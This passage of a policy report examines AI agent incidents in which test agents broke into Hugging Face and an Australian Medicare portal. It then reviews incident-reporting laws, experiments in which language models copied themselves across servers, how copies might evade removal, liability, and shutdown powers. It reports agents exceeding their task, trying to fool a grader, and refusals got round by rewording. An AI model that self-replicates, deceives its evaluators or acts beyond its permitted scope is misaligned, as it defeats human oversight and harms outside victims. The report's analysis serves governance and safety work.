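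Australia also joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, but Dynamic Business reports that the United States and China have not signed. Those two governments are best placed to act on the statement, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Tencent's cloud hosted the group of agents that Eicher and colleagues traced.

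### Would a reporting law have told Australia sooner?

Three sets of rules already require AI developers to report some incidents, or soon will. The Medicare case is a good test of them because the developer was in one country and the victim in another. The questions for each set of rules are whether the incident would count, how soon the developer would have to report it, and who would receive the report.

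California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The break-in probably didn't qualify. The law counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. If the break-in did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the deadline was 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

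One other category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might come closer to meeting this definition, since they were trying to fool a grader they believed was watching, but OpenAI could argue that cheating on a benchmark shows no increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that got past a website's weak security while looking for medical statistics almost certainly falls outside the category.

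California's law also doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, and it makes no provision for telling a foreign government. The state's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might conceivably be abroad, but nothing in the Medicare case came near that threshold. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised, so a victim could fail to recognise its own case.

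New York's RAISE Act cuts the deadline to 72 hours, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the 2026 incidents. Counting from 12 August, it would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. That report would have gone to a state office. New York also amended the act to follow California's law closely, including on what counts as a critical safety incident. If the break-in did not count as one, the shorter deadline would have made no difference to Australia.

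The EU's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office in Brussels and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
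- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Copying aggregate statistics from an Australian server is none of these. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI was still training. The act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is somewhat broader and sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. It's debatable whether that includes a model breaking into somebody else's site or mainly covers attacks on the model itself. Any report would go to Brussels. A German regulator might eventually have heard about the wiki this way, but the moderator deleting the agents' pages had no right to be told.

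None of the California, New York and EU rules would clearly have required a report of the Medicare break-in, and none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Early notice would have depended on a California, New York or EU official deciding to call the Australian government. That could work between friendly governments, but only if the official knew who the victim was and thought a minor intrusion was worth a call.

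These deadlines start when the developer finds out, so even a perfectly drafted duty would not shorten the first 54 days. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing. Australia's list of obligations is a step in this direction because it includes security controls at every stage of development.

A more important difference is that the Australian proposal, unlike the other three, would require the company to notify the Australian government itself. That rule would have helped in September, provided it covered minor intrusions as well as disasters. If many countries copied it, a developer whose agents had accessed sites in 30 of them might have to file 30 reports with different forms and deadlines. A company of OpenAI's size could manage that. A simpler version would require developers to notify the owner of any outside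 computer their agent had entered without permission, wherever the owner was, and to copy in the national cyber agency.

Two of the review's recommendations are in some tension. The fourth suggests protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, along the lines of Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The eighth raises the possibility of criminal penalties. A company that has just found an intrusion by its own agent may stay silent while its lawyers work out which applies. The two recommendations are compatible if the protection covers the report and the penalties apply mainly to concealment, but the government has not yet said when each would apply.

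All of these duties depend on the developer knowing what its agents did and being held accountable for it, as was possible in the Medicare case. With downloaded models, or copies that ran themselves, the victims or the companies hosting the computers would usually have to be the first to report what happened.

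## Can an AI system spread beyond the reach of a shutdown order?

Nobody has publicly documented an AI system spreading beyond the reach of a shutdown order. In the 2026 incidents, the agents' developers or testers could still switch the agents off. But in tests that year, models copied themselves from machine to machine without human help, once through four countries in under three hours. Whether such copies could outlast a shutdown order depends on how well they could support themselves and how quickly authorities could remove them.

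### What a copy needs to keep running

To keep running without its developer, an AI system needs access to a model, through either a copy of the weights or an account with a company that runs the model. It needs computing power, which for a capable model usually means specialised chips. It needs money to rent the chips, or else stolen accounts or other people's machines. Because hosts close accounts and clean up infected computers, it also needs a way to restart, such as a second copy elsewhere that can replace a lost one.

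Criminals have already restarted ordinary software after a police operation. Police from eight countries acted against the Emotet malware network in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026.

According to Gruetzemacher, a system operating worldwide would also depend on data centres, networks and power supplies, though copies might survive locally with only some of these. Authorities would shut down this infrastructure only as a last resort, because so many people rely on it.

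### What the tests have measured

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations containing 86 tasks that cover four abilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources such as computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. AISI tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks on new customers and to set up lasting copies.

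RepliBench tests each ability separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model could complete all the steps in sequence. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right 90 per cent of the time will finish the whole job only about a third of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI findings that scores rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025 and that no model tried to replicate spontaneously. AISI cautioned that the improvement came only in controlled, simplified environments.

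Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested several of the steps together. They told models to break into another server and set up a working AI model there. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

| Model | Runs that produced a working copy, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | 6% |
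| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |

In the longest run, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, the copy there broke into a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy broke into one in India. The team ended the experiment then, after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the Indian copy working and able to continue. An investigator following the same route would need help from three foreign governments, and a single formal request for evidence usually takes far longer than the whole run.

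The servers were easy targets, however, each with one deliberate weakness and no other defences. The researchers told the model which server to attack, but it had to find the weakness itself. They think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The copies also didn't have to earn money, and nobody tried to remove them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could have lasted a month.

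*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar test in an isolated network, using a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Individual attacks often failed, but the running copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attack worked, and disabling one copy did not stop the others.

The newest experiments used much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with small models that anyone can download. They split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so the boxes would need roughly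 half an hour to write a page.

In a separate test, the researchers put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm reached all eight in four of five trials when it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not combine them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. GLM-5.2 is larger than the model that ran on the TV boxes, and models small enough for such devices could not yet spread by themselves.

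Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, calls the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism. As Saxton reports, they treat their results as an upper bound because the machines had no passwords, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

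The researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They also found that small models did better when earlier copies left them notes. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a new copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent later. A population of copies might therefore improve without anyone training a better model.

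Even a much better test would leave doubt about what would happen in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers models up to mid-2025, rates the evidence on replication "speculative" and notes that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. A convincing experiment would require releasing a self-copying system on the open internet and then trying to remove it.

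### Could the copies support themselves?

METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". AI agents would acquire money and computing power, use them to run more copies, and hide the copies in scattered clusters of computers. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut these clusters down. But METR gave testing specifically for this threat a lower priority than testing for general autonomy and adaptation, which an agent would need to survive by itself.

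Leading developers have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both changes came while models were getting better at replication.

In a rogue-replication version of the scenario *AI 2027*, self-copying systems appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November. By early December there was no confirmed case, although well-hidden copies would not appear in the public record.

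Sceptics have a good argument that the resources each copy needs would limit an AI system's spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that large models need so much storage and computing power that a current one would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues put the rent for a suitable single-chip server at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week. For the number of copies to grow by half every week, each copy would have to earn about one and a half times its own rent.

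A rogue AI would find it difficult to earn enough to rent its own chips in a competitive market. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents could undercut human workers, but a rogue copy would also compete with legitimate agents run by companies that don't have to hide, and some of those agents would use better models. It would bid against the same companies for chips. It could take over somebody else's server to avoid the rent, but few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and owners have good reason to watch such expensive machines.

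Detection is less certain than the cost argument suggests. A spreading model causes large file transfers and heavy chip use, but so does ordinary AI work. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and they cite a 2024 median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. Copies would spread more slowly than the setup times imply, since a copy is unlikely to find a suitable target every hour. Still, the figures suggest that somebody would have to be looking for the copies already to catch them early.

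For now, a copy capable enough to earn the money to run itself needs expensive hardware that somebody is probably monitoring. A copy on a forgotten TV box might go unnoticed for years, but it would be too slow and unreliable to do much. These limits are weakening as small models improve. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR also expects agents running without permission inside AI companies to become harder to remove, and thinks their robustness will "increase substantially in the coming months".

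### Agents that rent their model

An agent can copy itself without copying the model's weights if it can pay for access to a model. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, stores each agent's distinctive features, including its instructions and memory, in a few text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts these files at about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. An agent could upload the files in about a second, then start OpenClaw on another server and connect it to the same commercial model.

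*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights, so this would not count. But it is much easier than full self-replication and, according to the essay, is likely to become a real problem sooner.

If every copy of a rogue agent uses a model from the same provider, that company can cut them all off by refusing their requests, wherever the servers are. The situation is then much like one where the developer still controls the computers. But the provider first has to recognise the copies. To a provider or a host, a rogue agent may look like any other web application that sends requests to a model, and blocking everyone who uses OpenClaw would also cut off many legitimate customers.

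Hosting companies can shut down an AI agent's servers and banks can stop its payments, but cryptocurrency payments are harder to block and servers that hide their location are harder to find. The agent could also switch to another company's model, so providers would have to share what they know about it. If every provider refused to serve it, the agent could still try to run an open-weight model on a rented machine. Blocks by commercial providers will therefore become less effective as open-weight models improve.

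### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot disable it remotely. Users can rename it, modify it and pass it on, and they can remove its safety training by training it further. In Air and colleagues' first test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, but the refusals were inconsistent and the team could get around them by describing the task differently.

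*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* assesses several ways to limit the spread of dangerous models. Governments could already restrict open releases or require developers to give access only to selected users. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, do not yet exist even as working prototypes. All of these measures must be in place before a model is released, so they can't stop the spread of one that people have already downloaded.

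Removing a harmful model from the main download sites is still worthwhile because it deters casual users and can make it harder for the model to copy itself. In a minority of successful runs in the Palisade experiment, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face rather than copying them from the machine it was leaving. Removal would prevent this unless the agent found the file on another site. Without a download source, the agent would have to transfer the weights from its own machine, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model, and a host might notice a transfer of that size. Removal would not stop copies that are already running, most of which had everything they needed on their own machine.

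As of late 2026, anyone can download an open-weight model that can spread across poorly protected machines, at least under test conditions, and no government can undo its release. In the Palisade tests, published in May, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, a closed model that was only two months old. By October, GLM-5.2 could complete the whole chain in Anthropic's simplified test.

### How fast would authorities have to remove copies?

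Some simple arithmetic helps here. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and their number grows by 50 per cent a week if nobody interferes. At the end of each week, authorities remove a share *d* of all copies, old and new. The total is then multiplied every week by

1.5 × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 copies, and their number would grow by half each week if authorities removed none. To reduce the total, authorities must remove more than a third of the copies every week. If they remove 20 per cent a week, the total still grows by a fifth each week and reaches about 6,200 after ten weeks. If they remove half each week, about 56 copies are left after the same period.

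Faster growth makes a self-copying AI system much harder to remove. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three and a half days, it would quadruple in a week, and authorities would have to remove more than three-quarters of the copies each week to reduce the total.

The calculation also changes if some copies are in a safe haven, meaning a country or host that will not or cannot act on requests to stop a harmful system. Suppose a tenth of new copies land in safe havens and stay there, while authorities still remove half of the copies they can reach each week.

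| Week | Copies if there is no safe haven | Copies if a tenth of new ones reach a safe haven | Of these, copies inside the haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 237 | 438 | 170 |
| 10 | 56 | 481 | 279 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,008 | 618 |

With a safe haven, the number of copies falls for six weeks, so the campaign seems to be working. The number then starts to rise, and after 20 weeks it is back where it began. The authorities are equally diligent throughout, but by then most of the copies are in the safe haven, where the authorities can't act.

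Even if authorities elsewhere removed every copy they could reach each week, the number in the haven would still grow by 5 per cent a week, because a tenth of the new copies made there would stay. That number would double about every 14 weeks, and the copies in the haven would keep sending new ones to other countries.

Besides a hostile state, a safe haven could be a hosting company that ignores complaints, or a country whose police have nobody to handle a shutdown request. Millions of household devices might have much the same effect if their owners don't know the AI system is running on them.

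This model leaves out the limits on computing power and money that sceptics emphasise. Growth would slow once copies had taken over the easiest machines or could no longer pay for new ones, and a haven with room for 100 copies could not hold 600. Some copies would also crash on their own. If many copies spread through the same security flaw, fixing it could stop them from using it to reach new machines. The model also treats the haven as permanently closed, but a host that ignores foreign police still has to buy its internet connection from another company, which may be in a country willing to act.

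The model is too optimistic in assuming that authorities can keep removing the same share of copies every week. They are likely to find the obvious copies first and spend much longer on the rest.

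## Who has the legal power to stop it or to punish someone?

Removing copies of an AI system from other people's computers takes legal authority as well as technical skill. Authorities cannot charge a program with a crime or extradite it, so they have to find a developer, operator or host and show that this person or company has a legal obligation.

Governments need different legal powers to stop the system than to punish someone, and a country can have plenty of law for punishment but very little that lets it order a stop. A trial can spend years on what a company's staff knew. An order to stop the system may have to take effect within hours, before anyone has worked out who was at fault, and it may have to go to a host who did nothing wrong.

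### Why hacking laws fit badly

Hacking laws in many countries require intent, which is the likely obstacle to a prosecution over the Medicare break-in. Members of the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on cybercrime, agree to outlaw intentional access to a computer "without right". The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intentional access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires both intent and knowledge that the access was unauthorised.

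These laws apply as usual to somebody who tells an agent to break into a bank, because the agent is just a tool. The 2026 incidents are harder cases, since nobody appears to have chosen the victims. Some agents recognised that they had gone outside their task, but courts have no established way to treat a program's reasoning as the intent of the company running it. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that analysed the summer's disclosures, thinks an agent's awareness that its targets were real could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but would not by itself settle intent.

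Proving recklessness helps prosecutors only a little. The US act punishes reckless damage, but only if the person intentionally broke into the computer. German law is more flexible, because courts generally treat people as acting intentionally if they foresaw a possible result and accepted it. A German prosecutor might argue that a company which kept launching agents after several break-ins had accepted the next one, though this argument would be much weaker for a first incident.

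The Budapest Convention requires its members to be able to hold a company liable when a manager's lack of supervision lets someone working under the company's authority commit a hacking offence for its benefit. But the offender must be a human being, so the rule doesn't cover an AI agent acting unprompted. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering would fill this gap.

It can also be unclear what the operator authorised. AISI had no power to authorise attacks on other people's projects, but Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that its instructions did not spell out what was prohibited online. That would make it harder to prove that anyone at AISI knew an attack would happen. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim, because GitHub confirmed that the agent had violated its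 terms. The owner of a web page that anyone can use without an account, such as the Medicare portal's public page, may have no contract to enforce.

Hosting companies usually can't be punished for what customers store on their servers until somebody alerts them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, a host is broadly not liable for a customer's illegal material as long as it doesn't know about the material, or acts quickly once it does. A clear notice from a victim can therefore expose a host to liability unless it acts quickly, long before any prosecution begins.

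### Who pays for the damage?

Intent matters less in civil law. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm the company could have foreseen. Hugging Face would have a fairly good argument that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI had started new runs only days after its agents caused an outage inside the company.

Fault is harder to divide when several companies are involved. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic's test agents had internet access because of a configuration error and a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The three organisations whose systems the agents entered had not noticed the intrusions. To prove whose mistake it was, they would need records that only Anthropic and Irregular hold.

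Many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Services Australia spent staff time on the Medicare break-in, but the agent damaged nothing of value on the server, so a claim might recover very little.

Under product liability, a victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A new EU directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It would be little help in most of the 2026 incidents, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market. OpenAI, for example, was still training the Medicare agent's model. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so hospitals and ministries would have to rely on other laws.

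American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A U.S. Senate bill would settle the question for AI systems by defining them as products. It also treats a developer that uses its own system as a deployer, which might bring a company's internal agents within the bill's scope. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a state law under which the developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. This wording could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because people routinely remove their safety training and a developer would struggle to call that unforeseeable.

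The institute has also drafted a much stricter law for catastrophic harms, under which victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. There is a good case for making developers pay regardless of fault, because they have the best chance of preventing such a disaster and victims can't inspect their tests. But a small developer whose agent did $100 billion of damage would go bankrupt and could pay only what it owned. Liability beyond that amount would not make it more careful unless the law also required insurance. The law would also not help victims of smaller intrusions like those of 2026, because it would cover only catastrophes.

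The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress fits those incidents better. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody intended the break-in. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

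Other American proposals stay closer to negligence. Stone, of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

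The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would move the law in the opposite direction. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms, such as those from an accidental escape, if they did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### How often does anyone order a stop?

Even the strictest liability law only gives companies a reason to be careful, and doesn't give officials the power to switch off an AI system. *The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines how often people stop harmful AI systems and what prevents people from stopping them. Perez had two AI models from rival companies separately classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, under fixed rules. He then set aside 187 incidents in which AI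 was incidental to the harm.

That left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing interrupted the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the other 241 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Technical cut-offs built into the system accounted for only 32 stops.

Perez found 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but nobody had the means or the authority to carry it out. In 506 of these, legal authority was missing. Among the 35 incidents involving systems that act over many steps with little supervision, however, 30 lacked a technical way to stop the system. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

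The 80 per cent figure includes one-off events that left little to interrupt, such as a security robot bumping into a child in a shopping mall, because Perez did not count it as a stop if a company withdrew a system after the harm was over. The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that somebody stopped in time.

The classification has weaknesses too. The two AI models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. His rules counted harm from deepfakes on platforms as a legal gap, which raises the share of incidents classified as lacking legal authority. His data end in May 2026, before the summer's incidents.

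Perez also examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a system in operation:

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it. The European Commission can separately make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.
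- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies.
- In Vietnam, state agencies can require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident.

None of the seven covers an agent's servers, chips or power supply. Perez proposes emergency orders to the companies that control this infrastructure, with written reasons, a short expiry date and prompt review. Without such orders, a government that can't reach the developer has no AI law to use against the company hosting the agent.

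But governments have more power than the number of AI laws suggests. Police with a warrant can seize a server whether or not it is running an AI model, and courts can issue injunctions. In June 2026, the United States stopped two of the world's most capable models without using any law written for AI.

### One government's order, felt everywhere

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

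Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic then trained a filter against the technique and restored the models worldwide on 1 July.

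The United States gave an order to an American company on American soil, and users in every other country lost access the same day. No other government had to agree. When a system still depends on its developer's computers, one government's order can work faster than any treaty. Other governments can't do the same to an American model. Australia could have asked Washington to act against OpenAI's agents, but it had no comparable power of its own.

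But the June order is a poor guide to dealing with a rogue system. Neither model was out of control, and the government used an export law, which restricts who may access a technology. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, the models could have kept running for Americans. An agent attacking foreign hospitals from a server in Virginia might have no foreign users, so an order barring foreigners might not stop it. A similar order about an open-weight model would have left every downloaded copy running.

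### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the government a power designed for stopping an uncontrolled AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from producing output and shut the system down completely.

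The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, confirm that it had obeyed and let the department check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order, and it could later go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

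A covered incident includes:

- interference with an instruction to shut down
- concealment of the system's actions from a monitoring mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
- pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. But that attack began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released, as *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly.

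The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably reply that the term still covers what the agents did. In the Medicare break-in, OpenAI wanted the agent to find out about medical spending but hadn't approved the method, so a court might decide that the agent was pursuing an intended goal.

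The bill would also do little about copies outside the developer's control. Its orders go to large companies that sell access to a model, and it gives the department no power over an independent data centre or a small firm running a downloaded model.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

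*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a rival draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic's own proposed bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that threshold.

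### Getting evidence from another country

A government without power over the developer usually has to start by finding out who is behind the attack. The main tools for getting criminal evidence across borders are treaties and EU rules, which differ greatly in speed.

| Tool | What an investigator can demand, and from whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | The other country's authorities can preserve data, then obtain and hand it over | Contact points answer day and night; no fixed deadline for handing over data | In force since 2004, with about 80 members |
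| Its Second Additional Protocol | A customer's identity, directly from a foreign provider; traffic records through the other country's authorities | 30 days for a direct request before the investigator can seek enforcement | Needs five ratifications; not in force in late 2025 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Much the same as the Budapest Convention, plus electronic evidence of other serious crimes | Contact points answer day and night; no fixed deadline for handing over data | About 70 countries signed in October 2025; needs 40 ratifications and was far short in early 2026 |
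| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Customer, traffic and content data, directly from a provider serving the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In use since August 2026; all EU members except Denmark |

In the hypothetical hospital case, Brazil, Finland and Canada all belong to the Budapest Convention. Brazilian police could ask Finland's contact point to have the server's data preserved at once, for at least 60 days, but they would then need a formal request to see most of it. The convention speeds up tracing an attack through several countries by requiring a member that discovers another provider in the chain to quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify it. Singapore had not joined by 2025, so Brazil would need another legal basis for obtaining the bank records.

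If the hospitals were in Germany, a German court could order the Finnish host to hand over the data within eight hours, because locking hospital staff out of their systems could threaten patients' lives. The host would have to comply regardless of where it stored the data. This is by far the fastest of the four tools, but only participating EU countries can use it.

None of these tools requires a named suspect. Investigators can open a case against persons unknown, as they do after most hacks. But the tools do require a criminal investigation. An intrusion by an AI agent looks like an ordinary crime at first, so the police can use all of them. Once the police learn that the agent acted without anyone's intent, they may no longer have an offence to investigate, and other countries can more easily refuse their later requests. A new offence of failing to prevent such an intrusion would help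 keep those requests valid, provided the country receiving them also treated it as a crime.

Like mutual legal assistance in general, these tools offer little help with a shutdown. Under the Budapest Convention, Brazil can ask Finland to search a server and seize its data, and members' own police should be able to make seized data inaccessible. Finland could therefore stop the agent while seizing the data. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and Brazil has no right to do it directly.

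The UN convention has a much wider potential membership, since Russia proposed it and China signed it. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi. Human rights groups object that governments could use its broad rules on serious crime to pursue critics abroad, and a state that fears such abuse may take longer to examine requests. For AI incidents, the convention's main advantage is that it might eventually include countries that will never join the Budapest Convention.

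### When may a state act on a computer abroad?

Consent is the simplest way around these procedures. If the Canadian company logs in to its own Finnish server and stops its agent, no government has exercised power in Finland. The Budapest Convention also lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another with the consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. That provision doesn't clearly extend to shutting a system down.

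Police have sometimes searched computers in other countries without those countries' consent. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries while investigating a child-abuse site whose users had hidden their locations. That operation drew much less protest from other governments, perhaps partly because investigators can't ask a country for permission until they know the computer is there.

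Governments disagree about what international law forbids. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country as unlawful. France takes a similarly strict view of intrusions into its own systems. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law contains no specific rule against violating sovereignty online, beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. Under the British view, secretly disabling a rogue agent on a foreign server might be lawful. Even then, the officers who disabled it could be committing a crime under the other country's law.

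A state that acts without consent could also try to justify its actions under international law. Self-defence normally requires something as serious as an armed attack. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take only in response to another state's breach of the law. The plea of necessity fits a rogue AI system best because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

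Brazil could not plausibly meet this test while Finland was responding to its requests. Its case would be much stronger if the copies were in a safe haven whose government had refused to act and people were about to die. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to cause the emergency. This might have been a problem for Britain if AISI's agents had escaped to foreign servers, because AISI is part of the British government. The United States would be in a stronger position after an accident at OpenAI, since international law doesn't normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's.

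### Must a state stop harm that starts on its territory?

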